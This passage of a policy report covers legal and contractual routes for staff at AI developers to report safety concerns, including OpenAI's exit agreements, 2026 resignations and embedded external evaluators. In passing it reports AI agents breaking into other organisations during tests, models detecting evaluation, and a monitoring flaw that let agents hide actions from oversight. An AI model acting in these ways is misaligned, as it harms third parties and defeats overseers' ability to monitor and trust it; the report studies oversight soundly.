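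This gap matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the examples of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the three Claude models that broke into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. By October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was treating events at the labs as the Act's first enforcement test. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers such tests, though a regulator could reply that a test that reaches another company's servers takes place in the real world.

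### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel for insiders on 24 November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider of these models can report in any EU language and attach documents. They can then follow the report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their name.

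According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the sender within fourteen whether it is the right body to handle the case. It should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Even the decision on whether the AI Office is the right body could therefore come after the evaluator's launch.

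AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three dedicated staff members receive all messages sent to the channel and need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. It calls the channel the first in the world to specialise in AI. AIWI gave the AI Office some advice on the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice. The Commission's page on the channel doesn't say how many people have used it or what happened to their reports.

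For the first eight months, confidentiality was the main safeguard, because the Directive did not yet automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches. To qualify for the Directive's protection, a person whose employer identified her would have had to show that the conduct she reported also broke an older rule, such as one on product safety or data protection. AIWI argued that the Directive had applied all along because the AI Act is itself a product safety law.

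That argument matters less now. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. Before the tool opened, Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection and to pass cases on to Brussels. But Ireland had not yet named an official recipient for reports about AI, so the Dublin evaluator may find the AI Office the more obvious place to report.

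The AI Office can also act on a report. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to repeat the test would suit the evaluator better than a fine.

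### What developers agreed to in the code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of what would indicate one include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving those who assess risk enough independence to do so without bias, acting appropriately on internal reports, and reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year.

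The most useful example for the evaluator is a promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks (the large-scale dangers of the most capable models), if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The promise applies even when no law has been broken, so an employee who tells the AI Office that a lawful threshold is too lax could invoke it, although the Directive would probably not protect her.

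The chapter offers all this only as examples, which is a weakness. A March 2025 draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment. Under the final version, a company that punished one employee could cite its annual reminders and well-used reporting channel as evidence of a healthy culture overall. The AI Office might not accept that argument, but the employee couldn't sue under the code.

Most leading Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers risk assessment. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in Europe, and their staff can report breaches of it.

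### Britain's older law

Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Their British staff rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act. The 1998 Act protects employees, agency workers and some contractors, but generally not job applicants or people genuinely in business for themselves. Employers in most industries have no legal duty to set up a reporting channel.

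The law protects a "qualifying disclosure", which is one where the worker reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a problem on a set list. The list includes a crime, breach of a legal obligation, environmental damage, danger to anyone's health or safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these.

Britain has no statute that requires a developer to test its models for catastrophic risk, but its whistleblowing law expressly covers obligations under foreign law. If the London evaluator's company sells the model in Europe, British law protects her when she reports a suspected breach of the AI Act to her manager in London.

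She can also report a danger without alleging any breach, and one person at risk is enough, compared with more than 50 under SB 53. But the danger must have occurred, be occurring or be "likely" to occur. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If a tribunal read it that way in her case, she would argue that launching the model would probably endanger people, even if an attack remained improbable.

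The law requires more of a worker the further from her employer she takes her concern. To tell her manager, she needs only the reasonable belief described above. To tell a "prescribed person" (a regulator or other body on an official list), she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her allegations are substantially true. Since 2013, protection has not depended on good faith, but a tribunal can cut her compensation by up to a quarter if she lacked it.

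As of 2025 the list included neither an AI regulator nor the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Health and Safety Executive takes reports of dangers to the public that arise from people's work. That might include a model that helps someone make a pathogen, but judging biology tests on AI models is far outside its usual work. Members of Parliament are on the list, but only for matters that another listed body covers.

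If the evaluator wrote to the AI Security Institute, she would therefore have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures, which also cover disclosures to the press. She must not act for personal gain, and her decision must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of several other conditions, such as having already told her employer substantially the same thing. She has told her manager, so she wouldn't have to wait three months. A confidential letter to government scientists would probably be easier to justify to a tribunal than a newspaper interview.

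If a company dismisses an employee mainly because she made a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, however short her service, and compensation is uncapped. She has seven days after the dismissal to ask a tribunal to keep her contract in force until the full hearing.

Recent reform in Britain has mostly concerned other problems. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of reportable matters from April 2026. While Parliament was debating it, the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer proposed an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and support people who report, but the Act didn't create one. A private bill from Lord Holmes, reintroduced in March 2025, would set up an AI Authority. Ministers could more simply add the AI Security Institute, by order, to the official list of bodies that receive whistleblowers' reports. The evaluator could then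 report to people who understand her transcripts, though the institute tests models by agreement with the companies and can't order a developer to delay a launch.

The Directive required the European Commission to report by December 2025 on how well the national laws were working and whether the Directive should cover more areas.

### An employee in San Francisco

The evaluator in California works on a model that her company will also sell in Europe. She can use the AI Office's tool, since it is open to people outside the EU, but whether any law protects her for using it depends mainly on where she works and under what contract.

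| Where she works | Can she report to the AI Office? | Does the law protect her for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act, subject to how Irish law implements the Directive |
| London | Yes | Possibly, under the British conditions for wider disclosures |
| San Francisco, on a Californian contract | Yes | Not under EU law, and probably not under Californian law |

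According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive applies if EU law governs the working relationship, regardless of citizenship. A colleague sent from the Dublin office to San Francisco on an Irish contract would therefore keep her European protection, while the evaluator at the next desk would have none.

California's laws only partly fill this gap. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of foreign law such as the AI Act, and SB 53 doesn't protect reports to foreign authorities. She would still be protected if she told the state attorney general that the test violated her company's published framework, but her employer might claim it dismissed her for sending confidential material to EU authorities.

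AIWI suggests that some Americans could get protection through the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. Using the programme requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises seeing a lawyer first.

For most staff in San Francisco, the main protection is that the company doesn't find out who raised the concern. The AI Office can keep the evaluator's name secret, but detailed questions about the biology test could reveal her identity, just as they could in an internal review. She can warn officials of this risk through the anonymous inbox.

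## Confidentiality agreements and public warnings by staff

An employee in San Francisco may keep quiet even when the law would protect her, because of what she signed when she joined and what she would lose by leaving. A typical package at an AI developer includes a confidentiality agreement, shares that she earns over several years, and a job that the company can end at any time. When she leaves, the company may offer her money in return for a promise not to criticise it. These terms can make people wary of talking about safety even if none of them mentions it.

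### How contracts and shares discourage complaints

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to share information the company hasn't made public. At an AI developer, that information usually includes test results, unreleased models and launch dates, so the agreement covers nearly everything the evaluator knows about her biology test. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secrets. A former employee who signed one could break it by saying on a podcast that the company tests its models badly.

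Shares promised to employees also discourage complaints. A portion of them "vests", or becomes the employee's property, every few months, and she forfeits the rest if she resigns or the company ends her at-will employment.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the company granted the evaluator 4,000 shares over four years, each now worth $600, and she has worked there for two years. She owns 2,000 shares worth $1.2 million and will earn another $1.2 million if she stays. If the company dismisses her for complaining, she loses the unearned half. If she puts the chance of dismissal at one in five, complaining has an expected cost of $240,000, which would double if the share price doubled.

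The $10,000 civil penalty she might receive under section 1102.5 would equal the value of about 17 of her 2,000 lost shares. A court could also award her the value of the rest, but she would first have to win her case, which might take years.

Vesting also gives her a reason to wait. In a year, another 1,000 shares will vest and the amount at risk will fall to $600,000, but the launch is in ten days. Many technology companies also make new grants to staff they want to keep, so she may always have some equity at risk.

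If the company could also cancel shares that had already vested, she would stand to lose $2.4 million, and the threat would continue after she left. OpenAI's exit documents contained such a threat until May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms of the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a passage from her article quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Because former employees couldn't mention the agreement, outsiders couldn't tell whether their silence meant that they had no complaints.

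OpenAI's termination letter gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested shares, but in two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which staff turned their shares into cash, and being unable to sell shares in a private company can be almost as bad as losing them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He expected the refusal to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and his public comments about it helped reveal the agreement.

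Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the apology alongside Piper's second article, which cast doubt on it. Business Insider reported that leaked documents showed that on 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that managed OpenAI's equity, which gave that company wide power to cancel shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had signed related documents.

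Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so Altman may have been telling the truth. OpenAI may also never have cancelled anyone's shares, but that is little evidence of whether the threat worked, because anyone who signed to keep their shares would have kept them.

OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms they had signed, except in agreements where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Senior people who negotiate their departures are more likely to have such agreements, and they may know the most about how the company makes decisions. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

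In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had also complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the contracts required staff to seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for information about securities fraud. SEC rules forbid impeding such reports, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

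The rule also applies to privately held companies. In September 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC hasn't said publicly what it did with the complaint about OpenAI.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said it would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. That October it added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clause existed.

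In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would also stop requiring new employees to work for six months before any of their shares vested. A new employee who sees something alarming in her first month can now resign without forfeiting all her shares, though she still loses whatever she would have earned by staying.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI. The four who still did signed anonymously, and the only current employee of any company to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

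1. They would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, and let staff take concerns about risk to any of those bodies or to the public, as long as trade secrets were properly protected.
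4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process that reached all three recipients, if an adequate one existed. Until such a process existed, they argued, staff should remain free to go to the public. They reasoned that employees could hold companies to account because companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their models and had only weak duties to tell governments. But confidentiality agreements, they said, let employees complain only to the company that might be at fault.

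The argument is strongest when an employee has no other way to raise her concerns. If a company wants her to agree not to publish them, it should offer an alternative that doesn't depend on the people whose judgement she doubts. Some alternatives have appeared since 2024, including the anonymous process and the attorney general's hotline under SB 53. But neither the law nor the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic provide an anonymous route to an independent organisation with the right expertise, so by the letter's standard the evaluator would still be free to go public.

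Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected that same week. He argued that releasing confidential information from leading AI companies could be dangerous even with good motives, and that the fourth principle would let safety staff do so on their own judgement. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. He thought protecting discussions of risk that included no confidential material would have been enough.

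A simple calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose 200 Anthropic employees read an unredacted Risk Report, and each has a 1% chance of publishing it in the mistaken belief that the public must see something in it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the report contained a recipe for a pathogen, nobody could withdraw it after publication. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits tends to decide for everyone.

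The calculation depends on what an employee publishes. The evaluator could write that the model refused a tenth of the questions and that the company counted the refusals as wrong answers. This would tell a rival company very little, and would help an attacker only by suggesting that the model may be more capable than its score implies. Publishing the transcripts could help an attacker more, since they might contain working instructions. The signatories said people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but their fourth principle would cover both disclosures. A narrower version could protect someone who reveals how a company assessed a risk, without protecting the release of dangerous content or training methods.

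If staff may warn the public only after other processes have failed, somebody has to decide when that has happened. An employee may think the processes have failed as soon as her manager disagrees with her. The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives a clearer test by setting a time limit for the authorities to respond. A time limit would work better for a lasting problem, such as a company that always rushes its tests, than for a launch ten days away.

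Achiam's alternative, which would let employees discuss risk in public as long as they revealed no confidential material, also has a drawback. The evaluator could say that she was worried about biological weapons but not that the scoring script was wrong, so her audience would have no way of checking whether she was right.

### What a contract cannot forbid

Developers don't have to accept the letter's principles, but American law limits what they can put in a contract. SB 53 forbids them to make or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from taking a protected concern to the officials and colleagues named in the Act, or from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. If the evaluator's agreement bars her from discussing test results with anyone outside the company, the company can't use it to stop her from telling the attorney general about a breach of its published framework.

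Because the section refers to employees, a company might argue that it can still hold someone to a confidentiality agreement after she has left. A person about to resign therefore has a reason to report before leaving.

Details of how an AI company tests its models could qualify as trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an employee from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she sues for retaliation, she can also use the secret in court, as long as she files any document containing it under seal.

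This immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law, so it may not help someone who reports a lawful danger. Because it refers to liability under trade-secret law, a company could try to sue for breach of contract instead, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract for that purpose. The immunity also doesn't excuse opening files without permission.

Neither law protects an interview with a journalist. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, helps a little, because it prevents non-disparagement clauses in employment and separation agreements from stopping a current or former employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. This includes conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Legislators wrote the Act mainly with harassment and discrimination in mind, so a court would have to decide whether it covers a breach of SB 53. The Act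 also lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. A former evaluator who told a newspaper that her company's lawful tests were poor would have to rely on the company's own promises for protection.

### The warnings of early 2026

The best-known warnings of 2026 were about the direction of a company or the whole industry. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February and posted his letter on X. He said he was proud of his work but that the world was in peril from connected crises, including AI and bioweapons (Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*). He also wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

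Sharma's work was close to risk assessment, but his letter didn't identify a bad test, a broken rule or a complaint that the company had ignored, so Anthropic had little to respond to. It told CNN that it was grateful for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, made a more specific complaint in the same week. She wrote in a guest essay in the *New York Times* that she had resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She had come to think that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

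Hitzig objected to a business decision about advertising in ChatGPT, not to a test for catastrophic danger. She could probably have raised it as an AI Safety Concern, but Compliance could have closed it on the grounds that the right people had made the decision. Her essay doesn't describe a formal complaint. OpenAI had said in January that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those principles, but worried that the company would later have strong financial reasons to abandon them.

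### A letter that the executives signed too

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Their argument, as summarised by the Greek news site Insider.gr in *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, is that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, but competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone.

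The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Kaplan had been the officer to whom Anthropic staff reported breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses, so they had little need for an internal channel or legal protection. The signatories asked governments and the whole industry to act, and they made no claim in the letter about how any company had assessed a particular model.

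Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the letter. Both companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models at the time, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon also signed the July letter, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In early September he resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His post got more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

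Coxon said he had shared his worries with his bosses at Anthropic and had considered moving to a safety role, but felt that even safety work there would make him "complicit in the race" (Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*). His bosses could have moved him to another team or listened more carefully, but they couldn't have ended the competition between companies. A compliance officer could have done even less, because racing a competitor breaks no law or company policy.

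His complaint touched on risk assessment, but he did not accuse Anthropic of getting an assessment wrong. He told Axios that models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. He had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected competition to push developers to skip steps in their oversight. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that his post treated the safety work as real but inadequate to the pressure on it.

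An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). This mostly answered an accusation Coxon hadn't made. The spokesperson came closer to his concern by saying that Anthropic supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models.

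Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. It is remarkable for employees to say such things shortly before their company sells shares to the public, but Anthropic's leaders had said similar things for years. The posts are therefore better evidence of the company's tolerance for gloomy forecasts than of how it would treat someone who published a disputed test score.

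Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes him more credible, though it doesn't show that he is right. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also accused of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI could have threatened to cancel those shares under the exit terms it used before May 2024.

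### Testimony in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering several bills on AI. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that he appeared voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so a subpoena can help a willing witness, who would have to be more careful about what he reveals if he volunteered.

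Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. This claim was more specific than his resignation post, and a regulator could investigate it. Kokotajlo criticised risk assessment directly, saying that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had received reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier and could make this argument because the company had already published an account of the incident.

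Turner gave the most detailed account of trying to change a decision from within. He objected to a contract between Google and the Pentagon that, he said, contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who according to Turner hadn't finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner left in June. He was concerned about how a customer might use a model rather than how Google had tested it, but a developer could just as easily launch a model while someone was still reviewing the evaluator's complaint.

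One of the council's bills would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines the city recovers, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The SEC already pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. If California paid 30% of the highest fine under SB 53, the evaluator would receive $300,000, a quarter of the value of the unvested shares in the invented example. That reward would make reporting less costly but not profitable. Someone who reported a danger that involved no violation would receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share.

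### Where an employee can get help

The evaluator may want a second opinion before she risks any of this. AIWI runs a service, Third Opinion, for people who have seen something worrying at an AI company and aren't sure how serious it is. It helps them write a question that contains no confidential information, finds independent experts and passes back their answers. Without naming the company or the model, she could ask whether it is normal to give a model one attempt per question and count refusals as wrong answers. If two experts called this a serious flaw, she would have a stronger claim to reasonable cause.

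Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, offers an online safe where people can deposit encrypted information. A worker can ask Psst's lawyers for help, or leave the information there until someone else deposits something similar. This suits people who each know part of a larger problem and don't want to be the first to speak. It would probably do little for the evaluator's own complaint, since only four people saw the result, but it could connect her with colleagues whose tests the company had also rushed.

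An employee should talk to her own lawyer before giving anyone documents. Attorney-client privilege generally protects what she tells a lawyer to get legal advice, even if she doesn't hire that lawyer. It doesn't cover a conversation with a friend, and it may not cover one with support group staff who aren't lawyers and don't work for one.

At a first meeting with a lawyer, an employee can safely explain her job, what she has signed, whom she has told and why she thinks the company may be breaking the law. If the lawyer needs a trade secret to assess a suspected violation, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects the employee when she shares it in confidence for that purpose. If she suspects the company is creating a danger but not breaking the law, she should start in general terms and ask the lawyer what more she may say.

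The lawyer doesn't need the transcripts to give initial advice, and the employee could still lose her job for copying them. She can write down their dates and where the company keeps them, so that a court or regulator can demand them later. She should also contact the lawyer from her own phone and email account rather than the company's, although the searches of staff phones at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that even her own phone may not stay private.

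## How outside evaluators, contractors and the public can raise concerns

The two biologists who tried the model for the evaluator's manager may not work for the developer. AI companies hire outside specialists for much of their testing, and researchers, customers and campaigners also look for faults once a model is on sale. Most of these outsiders have no unvested shares to lose, but they usually see much less than an employee does, and few can reach a director.

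### Contractors and hired testers

Suppose one of the biologists works for a laboratory that OpenAI pays to test its models, and she decides after rereading the transcripts that the in-house evaluator was right. OpenAI's reporting policy covers its "extended workforce", so she can write to Compliance or use the anonymous line. But under a footnote in the policy, these workers should go to their own employer first if the concern involves no OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. Their employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate".

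That makes sense for a dispute between two people at the laboratory. It works badly if she suspects a colleague there invented test results, because the laboratory would have to admit to its customer that it had delivered bad work. The footnote is in the policy's section on Misconduct, so she can apparently take a concern about the model straight to OpenAI.

OpenAI bans retaliation against contractors too, but it could decline to renew the laboratory's contract, and the reason would be hard to prove. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors. LawAI adds that firms providing evaluations aren't protected under the Act, even when they take part in a government investigation.

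The biologist may have more legal protection than the laboratory because she is an employee. In *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), a California appeal court held that section 1102.5 can cover reports of lawbreaking by someone other than the employer. If she told the attorney general that OpenAI had broken its published framework, and the laboratory fired her to keep its customer happy, she could probably sue the laboratory.

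OpenAI's directors might never hear of a contractor's complaint. SB 53 requires quarterly reports only on the process for covered employees, so a contractor depends on Compliance to pass her concern to the board.

An outside tester who finds a problem probably can't publish it freely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that people it hires to attack its models need its approval to release results, and that it has the final say on its system cards, the documents that accompany a launch. For independent assessors, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a pre-publication review for confidentiality and accuracy. Checking for accuracy can catch mistakes, but it also lets the company argue about the wording before anyone else has seen the finding.

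### Evaluators who work inside the company

External evaluators such as METR used to work from outside the developer, mainly on finished models. They often had limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

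Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it uses a model. Outsiders cannot learn about these procedures if they can only send questions to the model.

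Embedded evaluators therefore work inside the company. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tried this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. METR began a larger arrangement at Anthropic in October, and Apollo agreed terms with OpenAI in November. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes the first arrangement. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes the second. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives many of Apollo's terms.

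| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | The system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer |
| Access to staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names |
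| Limits on access | An escort on site, and devices that never left the building | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published for them |

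The OpenAI pilot found problems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits hadn't verified this when they published their summary in October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only the summary. METR and Redwood said that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing detail would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. METR had better terms a year earlier, when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. It read unredacted material, interviewed key employees and publicly gave its opinion of the redactions (METR, 2025).

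The agreement with Anthropic goes further, giving the METR team company laptops, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because much of the relevant information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic seems to have softened its position during the negotiations, since Reuters reported days before the announcement that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

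Few evaluators get METR's terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators on the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report at that level. METR has published its own reviews of the chapters on misalignment and automated research. If a biology test had a faulty scoring script, the outsiders best qualified to notice would need Anthropic's permission to say so publicly.

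OpenAI's November agreements are even narrower. METR will look at misaligned behaviour in one large training run, a narrower scope than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, thezvi reports. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training and will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four organisations is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. However, Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model.

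Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics soon pointed out that the actual arrangement was different. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

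### What employees can tell an evaluator

When an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If the in-house evaluator wrote to Apollo about her biology test, Apollo couldn't discuss it with her until it had involved OpenAI. Assessors can ask OpenAI to approve more people, but OpenAI would learn from a request to add her name that she had something to say.

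The assessors also cannot read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers: "They tell you what you're missing." METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Her position would be easier at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. But SB 53's list of people who can receive protected reports doesn't include outside evaluators, and section 1102.5 doesn't mention them either. If Anthropic later decided that she had told METR too much, her best defence would be that the company had encouraged her to talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, in a dispute that involved contact with outside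 evaluators, will probably make staff elsewhere cautious too.

Accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements don't mention any way for an evaluator to reach the board. Directors can read METR's published reports, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but the trustees have to initiate that review. Like anyone else, an evaluator could write to a director uninvited, but her non-disclosure agreement might limit what she could include.

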